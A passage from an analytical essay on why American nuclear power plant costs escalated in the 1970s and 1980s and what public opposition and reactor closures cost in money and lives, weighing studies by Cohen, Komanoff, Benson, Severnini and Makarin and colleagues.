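In the 1970s such changes came faster than builders could adapt to them. Touran (2020) reports that the number of engineering standards for nuclear equipment rose from 400 in 1970 to 1,800 in 1978. The regulators' staff also published guides explaining how to satisfy the rules. Benson counted 36 new guides on design and construction in 1973 and 30 revisions of older ones in 1978. These counts exaggerate the change somewhat, because a new guide often explained an existing rule. The staff also withdrew many guides in 1981, 1991 and 2010,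 sometimes because they were obsolete and sometimes because a binding regulation had replaced them.

### Bernard Cohen's calculation

Bernard Cohen multiplies two doublings to reach his claim that ratcheting quadrupled the cost of a plant. The first is that the overnight cost roughly doubled during the 1970s, after adjusting for inflation. He cites a study that found new requirements between the early and late 1970s increased the steel in a plant of a given output by 41 percent, the concrete by 27 percent, the piping by 50 percent and the electrical cable by 36 percent.

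The second doubling comes from longer projects. A project took about 7 years in 1971 and 12 years in 1980, so its owner paid more interest and bought more of the equipment at inflated prices. To allow for both, United Engineers, a construction firm that made cost estimates for the Department of Energy, multiplied the overnight cost by 1.45 for a project begun in 1973 and by 3.2 for one begun in 1980.

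This second doubling looks too large. Projects were longer in 1980, but inflation had also risen from 4 to 12 percent, which nuclear regulators didn't cause. If each factor is spread evenly over the years of its project, five extra years add about 26 percent to the cost at 1973 rates and about 62 percent at 1980 rates. By that estimate, even if ratcheting caused all of the first doubling, it multiplied the cost by between 2.5 and 3.2.

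It probably wasn't responsible for the whole of it. United Engineers made separate estimates for a typical plant and for the small group of plants with the lowest costs. This is how fast each grew from 1976 to 1988, without interest or inflation during construction:

| | Growth per year | Cost in 1988 (1976 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical nuclear plant | 13.6% | 4.6 |
| Cheapest nuclear plants | 8.4% | 2.6 |
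| Coal plant | 7.7% | 2.4 |
| General inflation | 5.7% | 1.9 |

The cost of the cheapest reactors rose only slightly faster than that of coal plants. These reactors had the same regulator as the others and bought the same materials at the same prices, but they needed less than half as much labour and only a fifth as much field supervision. Cohen's explanation is that new rules raise costs most when they are introduced during construction, and that some managers coped with this much better than others. Luck also mattered, because some plants had small containment buildings with little room for new equipment, and some had determined opponents. But if good managers could avoid most of the excess cost, the text of the rules can't be its only cause.

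Cohen argues that the rules were political. He points out that the lessons of Three Mile Island added only a few percent to the cost, and that research in the late 1970s found emergency cooling worked better than expected. But regulators couldn't have known that in 1973, when they were worried about the Idaho tests and the brittle cladding found at Oak Ridge. The Browns Ferry fire also revealed an alarming technical problem.

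### Komanoff's rival explanation

In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), the energy analyst Charles Komanoff agreed that stricter standards had driven up costs, but argued that regulators tightened them because the number of reactors was growing.

Suppose a country has 20 reactors, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of a serious accident. The country can expect one about every 500 years. If it builds 80 more reactors of the same kind, it can expect one every 100 years. To get back to one every 500 years, each reactor must be five times safer. Regulators may require this without pressure from protesters, and without thinking that the first 20 reactors were badly designed. A growing industry also discovers its faults faster. With 100 reactors running, a valve or pump fails somewhere every week, and regulators can apply the lesson to every plant under construction.

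The two explanations are hard to tell apart, because the number of reactors, their size and the strength of the opposition all grew together in the early 1970s. Benson's count of guides fits both explanations. The NRC issued new and revised guides more slowly from 1979, by which time utilities had stopped ordering reactors. Komanoff's theory predicts this slowdown, but the NRC's staff were also busy with Three Mile Island and had few new designs to write guides for.

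The explanations are also partly compatible. Regulators who tighten standards as the industry grows are trying to keep the total risk steady. They have a strong reason to do this if they expect an accident at any plant to cost them the public's confidence. Campaigners may have helped create that expectation even if they never asked for any particular rule.

Neither man was neutral, since Cohen campaigned for nuclear power and Komanoff predicted its decline and recommended efficiency and renewable energy instead. But independent researchers agreed with Komanoff about the trend. According to Multinational Monitor (1986), a team from Harvard and MIT found in 1974–75 that nuclear plant costs had been growing two to three times as fast as coal plant costs. William Mooz of the Rand Corporation then found that the rise continued without pause through the second half of the decade. Most of these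 increases came before Three Mile Island.

### An engineering account of the increase

A more recent study, *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), calculated how much each of 61 cost accounts, such as the reactor, the turbine and the engineering work, contributed to the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. It used the Department of Energy's figures for one standard Westinghouse design. Bernard Cohen used the same database, so the two studies don't confirm each other independently.

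Indirect costs made up 72 percent of the increase. These are costs for things that don't become part of the finished plant, including engineering design at the home office, supervisors' salaries, planning, temporary buildings on the site and payroll taxes.

Indirect costs accounted for 72 percent of the rise, but not all of them necessarily came from regulation. An engineer's salary is an indirect cost whether the engineer is applying a new NRC rule or fixing the company's own mistake. The database lists several causes, including new rules and codes, owners' reactions to them, changing designs, inflexible quality checks, too little engineering before construction began, and low morale.

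Eash-Gates and colleagues looked for the causes in one part of the plant, the containment building, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Its design stayed the same until 1987, but workers became much slower at building it, installing 40 percent less steel and half as much concrete per hour. Productivity fell across the American construction industry, but five or six times as fast on nuclear sites, with a sharp drop between 1979 and 1980, just after Three Mile Island.

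About 80 percent of the containment building's total cost increase happened after 1987, mainly because of a new design. Westinghouse wanted a building that could cool itself in an accident without pumps or quick action by operators. To let air flow between the steel shell and the concrete around it, engineers had to separate the two and make each strong enough to stand alone. The steel became five times as thick. This change was meant to improve safety, but it came from years of work by the manufacturer's engineers, mostly after the protests had faded.

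The researchers then attributed about 30 percent of the whole increase to safety inspectors and procedures interfering with the work on site, about 30 percent to research and development, and most of the remainder to a decline in performance that the rules hadn't directly required. In a survey at six plants, craft workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, and for about a quarter of that time they lacked the tools or materials they needed.

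The 30 percent for safety procedures is an estimate for one building, whose direct cost was only 3 or 4 percent of the cost of a plant. The estimate also depends on judgement. The research and development group includes some changes that companies made to meet new quality standards, so the total influence of safety rules was probably larger. The study didn't measure opposition, so it doesn't show how much of that influence came from opponents.

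### Why repeat plants cost more

Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the four standard reactor designs that American utilities used most. Costs rose for all four designs as companies built more plants, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. In most industries, costs fall as companies make more of a product.

Costs rose partly because utilities bought the same model of reactor but put it into different buildings, on different sites, with different contractors. Even when a builder learned something from the first plant, newer rules and poor site conditions could easily add more to the cost of later plants than the lesson saved.

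Komanoff found that building identical units saved substantial money, even at different sites. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, an August 2026 essay, Pielke makes the same point about the newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia. The second reactor cost less than the first, although the whole project went far over budget.

### The argument over other countries

Pielke argues that the rise in American costs was a policy choice, because some other countries avoided it. He relies mainly on a study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), who collected overnight costs for reactors in several countries. In 2010 dollars, American costs rose from about $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for some plants completed after Three Mile Island. French costs rose modestly, mostly when the utility moved to a more complex design. South Korean costs fell from about $3,500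 for the first commercial reactor to $1,690 for two begun in 1997.

In a 2017 reply, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected that Lovering and colleagues had made choices that hid the real cost of construction, and that the early experimental and demonstration reactors in the data were misleading.

Both objections have some merit. Overnight costs leave out interest, so comparing them favours countries and periods with long delays. By United Engineers' factors, a plant typical of the slow projects of 1980 could have a final cost almost three times that of a plant typical of the quick projects of 1967, even if their overnight costs were the same. Including demonstration reactors can reverse the trend. Japan's costs fell if the record starts with its first demonstration reactor, a tiny unit that cost about $12,400 per kilowatt, but rose if it starts with the commercial plants of the 1970s, from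 between $1,300 and $2,400 per kilowatt to between $2,200 and $5,700.

Eash-Gates and colleagues add that independently checked cost figures are mostly missing for China, Japan and South Korea. This makes the South Korean decline less certain, though the figures would have to be very wrong for costs there to have risen nearly as much as in the United States.

Pielke gives five reasons for the differences between countries: rule changes during construction, too many different designs, the price of imported parts, growing complexity, and the division of authority among many companies and agencies. He thinks the rule changes are the best documented. Reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and finished afterwards had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants. He attributes this difference to rework and redesign, which is too simple because the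 later plants were also usually larger, and costs had been climbing for years before the accident.

Public opposition isn't on Pielke's list, except as part of what he calls an adversarial licensing environment. A South Korean case suggests why opposition may matter less when authority is concentrated. In the 1990s, after political reforms gave local governments more power, Yonggwang county cancelled the construction permits for two reactors and delayed the start of work. Benson (2019), in *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*, uses this as an example of local democracy hindering construction. Yet these seem to be the same two reactors that set the country's record for low cost. Once work began, the state-owned utility could build to a design it already knew.

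### Comparing American states

In the paper, Benson mainly tries to isolate the effect of opposition by comparing American states. If opponents made reactors more expensive, reactors should have cost more in states where opponents had more political support. Coal plants provide a check because they need many of the same workers and materials but attracted much less protest in the 1960s and 1970s. If coal plants also cost more in those states, the likely cause is something that affects both kinds of plant, such as high wages.

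Benson had overnight costs for 111 nuclear and 116 coal plants. He allowed for each plant's size and starting date, the state's income and education, whether the state had a law setting wages on public works, and several features of the reactors. He then tested four measures of a state's politics, one at a time. The table gives the change in the logarithm of cost for each, with the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, in brackets:

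| Measure | Nuclear | Coal |
|---|---|---|
| State policy more liberal by one standard deviation | 0.187 (0.060) | 0.032 (0.106) |
| Citizens more liberal by one point out of 100 | 0.008 (0.003) | −0.002 (0.004) |
| One percentage point more people wanting higher environmental spending | 0.055 (0.023) | 0.018 (0.024) |
| One more registered environmental group | 0.009 (0.014) | 0.002 (0.011) |

A rise of 0.187 in the logarithm means the cost is about 21 percent higher, so a reactor that would have cost $2 billion in an average state would have cost about $2.4 billion in a clearly liberal one. The estimate is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Benson found no clear effect for coal.

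This is the best evidence that politics made American reactors more expensive, but it has several weaknesses. Benson never measured opposition to any particular plant. Liberal states differ from conservative ones in many ways, and strict building codes or strong unions might raise the cost of a reactor more than that of a coal plant even if nobody protested, because a reactor takes far more labour to build. When Benson adjusted for the local cost of living, the estimates hardly changed in size, but many became only marginally significant.

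The comparison with coal plants is also a weaker check than it seems. The true effect on their costs could be anywhere from a decrease of about 16 percent to an increase of about 27 percent, which includes the 21 percent increase for nuclear power. The data therefore can't rule out that politics affected both kinds of plant equally. The two groups also went through different periods of inflation and regulation, because all the coal plants were finished before 1978, while many of the reactors were still under construction in the 1980s.

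The number of environmental groups seems to be the most direct measure of opposition, but it doesn't significantly predict cost. This is only weak evidence against the idea that organised campaigners caused the extra cost, because the estimate is imprecise. The estimated effect of seven more groups, about one standard deviation, ranges from a saving of about 12 percent to an increase of nearly 30 percent. The number of groups may also matter less than what they do. Juanita Ellis made Texas Utilities rebuild thousands of pipe supports with only one group.

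Benson's later study of licensing suggests a possible link between politics and cost. After the Calvert Cliffs ruling, liberal states filed many more documents when reactors in their territory applied for operating licences. Reviews were about 9 percent longer when a state was one standard deviation more active. But the study doesn't prove that the documents caused the delay, and a longer review doesn't by itself explain a higher overnight cost, which excludes interest. If opponents were responsible for the 21 percent, they must also have caused more work on the plant.

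Benson's comparison of states also can't measure any effect that opposition had on costs through federal rules, which apply in every state. If the national movement persuaded the NRC to demand more from every reactor, costs rose in Texas as well as in New York, and that increase wouldn't appear as a difference between states.

### Accidents, opponents and plain delay

Some of the money spent on nuclear construction went on meeting rules that followed an accident, some on meeting rules that opponents had demanded, and some on delays that didn't change the plant. People who say that opponents made nuclear power expensive often combine these costs.

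Accidents led to many new rules. *Can Nuclear Power Compete?* (2005) names the Browns Ferry fire and Three Mile Island as the reasons licensing slowed in the late 1970s and retrofits increased. The cost of these changes is harder to estimate. Touran puts retrofits at about 28 percent of a plant's capital cost on average, and attributes 12 percent of that retrofit cost to Three Mile Island, 50 percent to other regulation, and 38 percent to improvements that utilities chose to make. On these figures, the accident accounted for a little over 3 percent of a plant's capital cost, which agrees with Bernard Cohen's "few percent". The figures don't seem to include the wider disruption at half-built plants after the accident, when regulators and builders both became more cautious.

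Regulators would have reacted to the fire and the meltdown anyway, but opponents influenced how far the regulators went, as UCS did with the 1981 fire rules.

Far fewer rules can be traced mainly to opponents. The clearest examples are the environmental reviews that followed Calvert Cliffs and part of the 1973 criteria for emergency cooling. Linda Cohen found that plants with construction permits from 1968 to 1970 cost roughly 30 to 45 percent more than those from 1967, after adjusting for inflation and size. She linked the increase to emergency cooling systems that the plants' owners had to refit. If she was right, opponents can be blamed for only part of the increase, because they hadn't discovered the cooling problem.

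The added cost most clearly connected with opponents came from delay. In Linda Cohen's sample, a construction permit took about 12 months longer when a well-organised group intervened. She estimated that each month of delay added about 0.8 percent to the cost of the plant, because the utility had already ordered major components and signed contracts for skilled labour. At that rate, a 12-month delay would add about 10 percent to the cost of a typical contested plant, or 4 percent using the Congressional Budget Office's lower estimate of a third of one percent a month. Well-organised groups took part in 30 of the 92 cases in which regulators issued a permit, so the average increase across all the plants is between 1 and 3 percent.

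These numbers are rough because about two-thirds of the plants in her sample weren't finished, and for those she had to use the owners' forecasts, which had usually been too low. A late permit could also expose a plant to rules it would otherwise have escaped. She tentatively estimated that this effect ranged from a large extra cost in some years to a small saving in others.

The worst delays came at the end of a project, when the owner had already borrowed nearly all the money. At Seabrook, Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts refused to take part in emergency planning, and the finished plant stood idle for about three years. Bernard Cohen estimates that the delay cost a billion dollars. None of that money went to improving the reactor. But few plants faced a fight like this, so such fights can't explain the rise in costs across the industry.

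Delay therefore explains little of the national cost increase, though it explains much of the increase at a few plants. The cost of the rules that opponents inspired is much less certain. It could be small, if Komanoff is right that regulators would have tightened standards anyway, or it could be most of the cost of what Bernard Cohen calls ratcheting. Even if opponents were responsible for a fifth of the cost of a reactor in a liberal state, that would not explain why costs rose several times over nationwide.

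### Campaigners who wanted reactors to cost more

Some opponents were trying to make nuclear power more expensive. Benson describes consumer advocates who took part in state utility commission hearings specifically to destroy the economic case for nuclear power. These commissions required utilities to supply electricity at the lowest possible price. If a reactor cost more than the alternatives, a commission could refuse to make customers pay for it, even if the NRC was willing to license it.

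Campaigners also had a legal reason to argue about cost. Only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, so a state that banned reactors as dangerous would have lost in court. California's legislature got around this in the 1970s by presenting its ban on new reactors as an economic measure. Nobody knew what it would cost to store spent fuel indefinitely, and the state said it wanted to protect residents from that cost.

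Many opponents also believed that nuclear power had never really been cheap. On this view, the low prices of the early 1970s left out part of the cost of waste and safety, and stricter rules only made utilities pay what they should have been paying already. Komanoff (1985) added that the industry and the government had made bad forecasts and treated them as facts. He thought the reactors still to be finished or cancelled after 1982 might waste as much as $100 billion. Someone who expected that would think customers were better off when a utility gave up on a reactor early.

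This is a reasonable defence of rules that reduce a real danger. In Benson's data, equipment to remove sulphur dioxide added about 43 percent to the cost of a coal plant. Few would call that a waste, because it kept the gas out of people's lungs. The defence doesn't cover a year that a finished reactor stands idle, or a rule that adds cost without reducing risk.

But that distinction hardly mattered to some opponents. Amory Lovins and others wanted energy to come from small sources that ordinary people could control, and considered nuclear power, however safe, incompatible with a democratic society. Several leading environmentalists said they preferred coal, at least as a "bridge fuel". If they were right about coal, a rule that made reactors more expensive was worth having even if it didn't make them safer.

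## Reactors that were never built or closed early, and what replaced them

American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s, and several governments later closed reactors that still worked. Opponents deserve credit or blame for this only if the owners would otherwise have built more reactors or kept existing ones open. Whether this made anyone safer depends on what produced the electricity instead.

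### Whether opponents stopped the reactors

The environmental writer Mark Lynas blamed the Three Mile Island accident and a new protest movement for ending dozens of reactor projects that were planned or partly built. Reason's *The Political Sabotage of Nuclear Power* similarly says that the accident frightened the country and empowered the activists. Koomey and Hultman quote Lynas and disagree with him in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*. They point out that new orders had nearly stopped before the accident, and that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973.

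Koomey and Hultman also distinguish between reactors already under construction and reactors not yet ordered, which Lynas lumps together. The accident clearly delayed some of the plants under construction and made them more expensive. But Koomey and Hultman doubt that utilities would have ordered any more reactors without it, given weak demand and high interest rates. Competition made new orders even less likely. A 1978 federal law opened the market to independent power producers. Output from these and other non-utility generators grew from 71 billion kilowatt-hours in 1979 to almost 400 billion in 1995. Utility customers had usually paid for cost overruns on reactors, but a competitive market shifted that cost to investors, who didn't want to bear it.

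The sociologists John Campbell and James Jasper put more weight on institutions. In *Collapse of an Industry* (1988), Campbell argued that the American industry was too fragmented to standardise its designs or plan its finances properly. Jasper's *Nuclear Politics* (1990) compared the United States, France and Sweden. All three had protests, and all had ambitious nuclear plans after the 1973 oil shock, but their programmes diverged. Jasper attributed this mainly to the politicians and officials in charge. Institutions and opposition aren't entirely separate explanations, because the fragmentation that made American reactors hard to manage also gave opponents many places to fight them.

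In reply to Hultman and Koomey, Poberejsky and Gex say that only three reactors had been cancelled during construction before Three Mile Island, while utilities abandoned 32 half-built reactors between 1980 and 1984. To estimate how many reactors the United States would otherwise have had, they used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match the American record before 1979. The comparison suggests that the country could have had about 200 more reactors today.

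That is more than all the reactors American utilities ever cancelled. Poberejsky and Gex assume that only the accident pushed the country off its earlier path, although utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by then. They also estimate that reactors would have become about three times as powerful, and that nuclear power would have replaced all coal by 2002. Their figure of 2.3 million avoidable deaths depends on these estimates, so it is probably far too high even as a measure of the accident's effect, and it is weak evidence about the effect of protest.

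Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, studied 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. She found that Three Mile Island had no worldwide effect on reactor construction but Chernobyl did, though construction starts had already been falling since 1977. She expects an accident to have a lasting effect in the country where it happens, and possibly in places that receive fallout or where the government faces severe public pressure.

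Even a formal victory for opponents could have little effect. Sweden held a referendum after Three Mile Island, and the government decided to phase out nuclear power by 2010. It then allowed new plants to load fuel and others to be built.

Opponents had a much clearer effect in Taiwan. Activists linked nuclear power to the old authoritarian government, and the Democratic Progressive Party made opposing nuclear power part of its identity. According to Lovering's *When Power Becomes a Liability*, the party committed to a phase-out after winning the presidency in 2016, and all six reactors closed between 2018 and 2025. In Poland, protests grew after Chernobyl and turned against the plant the government was building at Żarnowiec, on the Baltic coast. London Ukrainian Review's *The Political Afterlife of a Nuclear Catastrophe* describes sit-ins and rooftop occupations. The government abandoned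 the plant in 1990, and Poland continued to get most of its electricity from coal.

Public opposition probably ended some American reactor projects that were already in financial trouble, and in a few other countries it decided whether reactors were built. The effects of closing a working reactor are easier to establish, because nobody has to guess whether a utility would have built it.

### Four sets of closures

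When several reactors close suddenly, economists can compare places that had to make up the lost electricity to places that didn't. This is a natural experiment, in which events divide people into groups roughly as a researcher would.

In 1985, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility, shut all five of its working reactors, the three at Browns Ferry in March and the two at Sequoyah in August. *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health* (Severnini 2014, final version published 2017) examined almost 56,000 births near TVA's coal plants in the 18 months before and after the shutdown.

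The reactors had been producing about 1,800 gigawatt-hours a month, and he found that coal plants replaced essentially all of it, with about a quarter coming from the Paradise plant in Kentucky. Airborne particles in the surrounding county rose from 40–50 micrograms per cubic metre to 50–60. Compared with babies born near coal plants whose output had barely changed, babies born there after the shutdown were about 134 grams lighter, and the pregnancies were almost four days shorter. The average birth weight had been 3,267 grams.

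Severnini found no clear effect on birth weight near the Cumberland plant, where particle levels rose by a similar amount but started lower. He suggests that particles do measurable harm to babies only above about 50 micrograms. But the whole effect comes from one county, so some other local change in 1985 could have caused part of it. His estimates are also at least twice as large as those in medical studies of air pollution. In Science News' *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line*, he called the difference "really, really surprising".

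The shift to coal is much better established than the effect on birth weight. A drought had also cut the Tennessee Valley Authority's hydroelectric output in 1985, so the utility had few other ways to replace the reactors' power.

Protesters didn't directly close these reactors. The NRC had become stricter after Three Mile Island, and its inspectors found 652 violations at Browns Ferry between 1981 and 1984. TVA closed Sequoyah after its own contractor reported that the reactors couldn't be shut down safely in an accident. These were good reasons to stop the plants, and Severnini didn't try to measure the accident risk that the shutdown removed. But the coal smoke was just as harmful, whatever the reason for the shutdown.

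At the San Onofre nuclear plant in California, one reactor was already down for maintenance in January 2012 when the other developed a radioactive leak, and neither ran again. The plant had been producing about 8 percent of the state's electricity, according to Davis and Hausman's *The Value of Transmission in Electricity Markets* (2014). In the published version, *Market Impacts of a Nuclear Power Plant Closure* (2016), they found that gas plants inside California replaced most of the lost electricity, at an extra cost of $350 million in the first year. The pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute's *Closure of San Onofre Nuclear Power Plant Increased Emissions in California* estimates that the closure added 37 million tons of greenhouse gas emissions.

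San Onofre was broken when its owner retired it. NucNet's *Study says San Onofre shutdown led to higher electricity prices increased CO2* notes that nobody knew what the repairs would cost or whether regulators would let the plant restart. The Breakthrough Institute says the owner retired it "after protracted opposition", and opponents may have made permission to restart less likely. New York's Indian Point plant, by contrast, closed because of a political settlement.

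Other American reactors have closed because they lost money. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island shut in 2019, although its licence ran until 2034. Physics Today attributes the decline in American nuclear capacity partly to cheap natural gas and slow growth in demand.

Germany is a better test of opposition because it closed reactors that hadn't broken down, after an accident on the other side of the world. An earlier government had agreed in 2000 to phase out nuclear power, but Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives. Three days after the Fukushima accident in 2011, it cancelled the extensions. By August it had permanently closed eight of the country's 17 reactors and promised to close the rest by the end of 2022.

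Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly output records to predict how German power stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that fossil fuels replaced much of the lost electricity and made local air pollution worse. They estimated the cost to society at three to eight billion euros a year, as reported in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024). Decades of campaigning had made a phase-out a respectable policy before Fukushima, so opponents of nuclear power can claim a large share of the responsibility for the closures and their costs.

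After the Fukushima accident, operators in Japan idled the country's whole reactor fleet. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) found that electricity prices rose more in regions that had depended more on nuclear power, and that people there used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. A 2019 version of the study estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the 21 largest cities, home to about 28 percent of the population. The researchers concluded that the higher prices had caused more deaths than the accident. By 2026, according to Heatmap, the Japanese government was concentrating on restarting the idle reactors and even expanding the fleet.

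Counting only the fossil fuel plants that replace a reactor leaves out deaths from cold. If people make up for the missing reactor by using less electricity, the risk of such deaths depends on whether they insulate their homes or heat them less.

### The 318 million life-years

Makarin and colleagues try to estimate the cost of the whole slowdown in nuclear construction after Chernobyl. They collected data on the 34 countries that have ever built a nuclear power plant and compared how fast the number of operating reactors grew before and after April 1986. The average country added 0.301 fewer reactors a year after the accident. They multiplied this by the number of countries and the 38 years since:

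0.301 × 34 × 38 = 389 missing reactors.

To find out what the missing reactors would have done for air quality, they looked at satellite measurements from 2001 to 2020. When a new nuclear plant started up, the amount of particles over the nearest city fell by more than 15 percent. They converted this into life expectancy using an index from the University of Chicago, and multiplied by the population affected. A new plant came out as saving 816,058 years of life, and therefore:

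389 × 816,058 = about 317 million life-years.

The paper gives the total as 318 million, of which 141 million are in the United States and 33 million in the United Kingdom.

Each step is less certain than the precise numbers make it look. The 95 percent confidence interval around 0.301 is about 0.05 to 0.55, so the same multiplication could give anywhere from about 70 to 710 missing reactors. The calculation also multiplies 389 reactors by 816,058 life-years, which is the effect of a whole plant, and many plants have two or more reactors. If the average plant has two, the total falls by half.

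The figure Makarin and colleagues use for life-years saved per plant also looks too large. Coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, and a large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing one with coal would cause about 200 deaths a year. If each person loses ten years of life, the total over 38 years is 76,000 life-years, less than a tenth of their figure. Even a plant with two such reactors would save less than a fifth of it.

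The American estimate also overlooks the delay between ordering a reactor and starting it up. Makarin and colleagues extrapolated the earlier trend and concluded that the country was missing 173 reactors because of Chernobyl. But a reactor that started up in 1985 had usually been ordered in the early 1970s. The number of operating reactors was still rising when Chernobyl exploded only because utilities were finishing old orders. There had been no new orders since 1978, so the rise would soon have ended anyway. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a blog post about the paper, says Chernobyl ended reactor construction and describes as surprising how little effect Three Mile Island had on it. The delay explains most of why Three Mile Island's effect looks so small.

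Makarin and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say the estimates "should not be interpreted literally", partly because their pollution data begin long after Chernobyl. They also couldn't put a value on the meltdowns that a smaller industry may have avoided. They labelled the paper preliminary, and Makarin's page lists it as having a "major revision coming".

Marginal Revolution describes the Chicago index as on the high side but accepts the main conclusion, that Chernobyl killed many more people by slowing nuclear construction than by releasing radiation. That conclusion could be right even if the estimated total is far too high. One percent of the total would be about 3 million life-years. If radiation from Chernobyl eventually causes 30,000 fatal cancers, and each shortens a life by 15 years, the direct loss is 450,000 life-years.

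### Older reactors

A movement that stops new plants may also keep old ones running. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, the average reactor in a democracy became 3.75 years older relative to the average in other countries. Countries that needed electricity and weren't building new reactors ran their existing ones past their planned retirement dates.

To see whether this was dangerous, the paper estimates how risk varies with a reactor's age and generation, using a database of accidents and lesser incidents from 1950 to 2014. Predicted risk in democracies rose by 0.053 relative to other countries, about a quarter of the average of 0.196. Newer designs are also much less likely to melt down. The paper cites estimates of 3 to 60 cases of core damage per 100 million reactor-years for the latest generation, against 1,000 for the previous one.

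This is a real drawback of blocking new reactors, and opponents rarely mention it. But the 0.053 is a prediction based on a reactor's age and type, and owners can replace worn parts and train their operators better. Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell by about 90 percent between 1985 and 2007, even as the reactors got older. Some of the age gap also appeared because countries such as China were building new reactors, which lowered the average age of reactors outside the democracies without making any reactor in a democracy more dangerous.

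### Coal companies and miners' unions

Makarin and colleagues think the slowdown happened because the fossil fuel industry took advantage of the fear that followed Chernobyl, not because citizens protested. They examined votes on nuclear bills in the US Congress between 1979 and 2014. Members who received more money from fossil fuel companies were less likely to vote for nuclear power after Chernobyl, especially on close votes, but not before it. Fossil fuel companies' donations rose by roughly 40 percent relative to those of other companies in the 1986 election cycle, though this estimate is only marginally significant.

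Newspapers that had carried more fossil fuel advertising published more anti-nuclear articles after the accident. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions began making many more speeches against nuclear power, but didn't talk more about health or clean air in general. The unions had just lost a long strike against a government that saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on coal miners.

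The evidence is consistent with lobbying but doesn't show how many reactors lobbying stopped. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, an earlier abstract by Qian (2023), reported a larger slowdown in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. Those countries have stronger fossil fuel lobbies, but they also have cheaper alternatives to a reactor.

Activists and fossil fuel companies sometimes worked on the same side. Makarin and colleagues repeat a report that the head of Atlantic Richfield, an oil company, gave $200,000 to Friends of the Earth in 1970. Even if the group's members were sincere, some of the apparent effect of a protest movement may be the effect of a competitor's money, and the study can't separate the two.

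### Deaths per unit of electricity

The statistics site Our World in Data estimates how many people each energy source kills per terawatt-hour through accidents and air pollution. Its figures are about 24.6 for coal, about 2.8 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power. The nuclear figure, which Grout (2026) quotes, includes the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima.

Under the break-even formula, closing a reactor reduces deaths only if the substitute replaces less than 1/k of its output, where k is the substitute's hazard compared with the reactor's:

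| Substitute | Deaths per terawatt-hour | k | Closure reduces deaths if the substitute replaces less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 | 820 | 0.12% |
| Gas | 2.8 | 93 | 1.1% |
| Wind | 0.04 | 1.3 | 75% |
| Solar | 0.02 | 0.7 | any share |

The differences in death rates between nuclear, wind and solar power are too small to take seriously, but coal is far deadlier. At current rates, a large reactor kills about one person every four years on average, while a coal plant with the same output kills about 200 people a year. Both figures are roughly ten times higher than the older ones Bernard Cohen cited, but the ratio between them has hardly changed.

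If a campaign also makes the remaining reactors safer, coal can replace slightly more of the lost output before the campaign does net harm. In the earlier example, where a campaign makes reactors 30 percent safer and 20 percent less productive, the limit is about 0.27 percent of the lost output. In the Tennessee Valley, coal replaced nearly all of the lost nuclear output.

The nuclear death rate depends on how many people Chernobyl will eventually kill. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) cites a projection of tens of thousands of cancers across Europe over 80 years, nearly all of them impossible to distinguish from cancers with other causes. The UN's scientific committee on radiation questions the model behind such projections, according to the Anthropocene Institute's *What if Chernobyl had been a coal burning power plant* (2026). Reactors worldwide have produced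 about 100,000 terawatt-hours, so 30,000 deaths from Chernobyl would add 0.3 deaths per terawatt-hour. Nuclear power would then be 11 times as deadly as in the table, and coal would still be about 75 times as deadly as nuclear.

### When the substitute wasn't coal

Defenders of the anti-nuclear movement can object that coal often didn't replace the missing reactors. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission projected that the United States would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016. According to Scientific American, 500 would have been enough to meet the country's average electricity use that year. Most of the projected reactors therefore weren't needed, and nobody burned coal in their place.

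This is a good argument against counting every planned reactor, but it is weaker for reactors that utilities had started to build. A finished reactor is cheap to run, so even a utility with too many power stations would probably have run it and used its coal plants less. That would have reduced air pollution, although customers would have paid for more capacity than they needed.

The argument is weaker still for reactors that were already running. When they close, other plants have to replace their output immediately, and these are usually fossil fuel plants with spare capacity. *Nuclear and Coal Power Generation Phaseouts Redistribute U.S. Air Quality*, a modelling study, simulated a year of the existing American grid without nuclear power and found that coal, gas and oil plants made up for the lost output. A country that plans a closure 15 years ahead can build wind farms first, but it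 would save far more lives by using them to replace its coal plants and keeping the reactors.

### Waste, weapons and rare disasters

Many opponents were worried about waste that would stay dangerous for thousands of years, rather than trying to minimise deaths per terawatt-hour. The United States still has nowhere to put that waste permanently. Von Hippel (2025), in *U.S. promotion of nuclear power during the Biden administration*, describes the country's inability to site a deep repository as a burden on the industry. Closing reactors limits future waste, but the country needs a repository for the existing waste in any case.

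Opponents also feared that nuclear power would help more countries build nuclear weapons. One statistical study that Csereklyei reviews found no sign that countries start civilian programmes to get weapons, although a government's intentions can change later. War is another danger, and death rates based on past accidents can't capture it. *Atoms for Peace and Atoms for War* (Budjeryn, 2026) describes how Russia created unprecedented dangers at Ukraine's civilian nuclear sites after its full-scale invasion in 2022.

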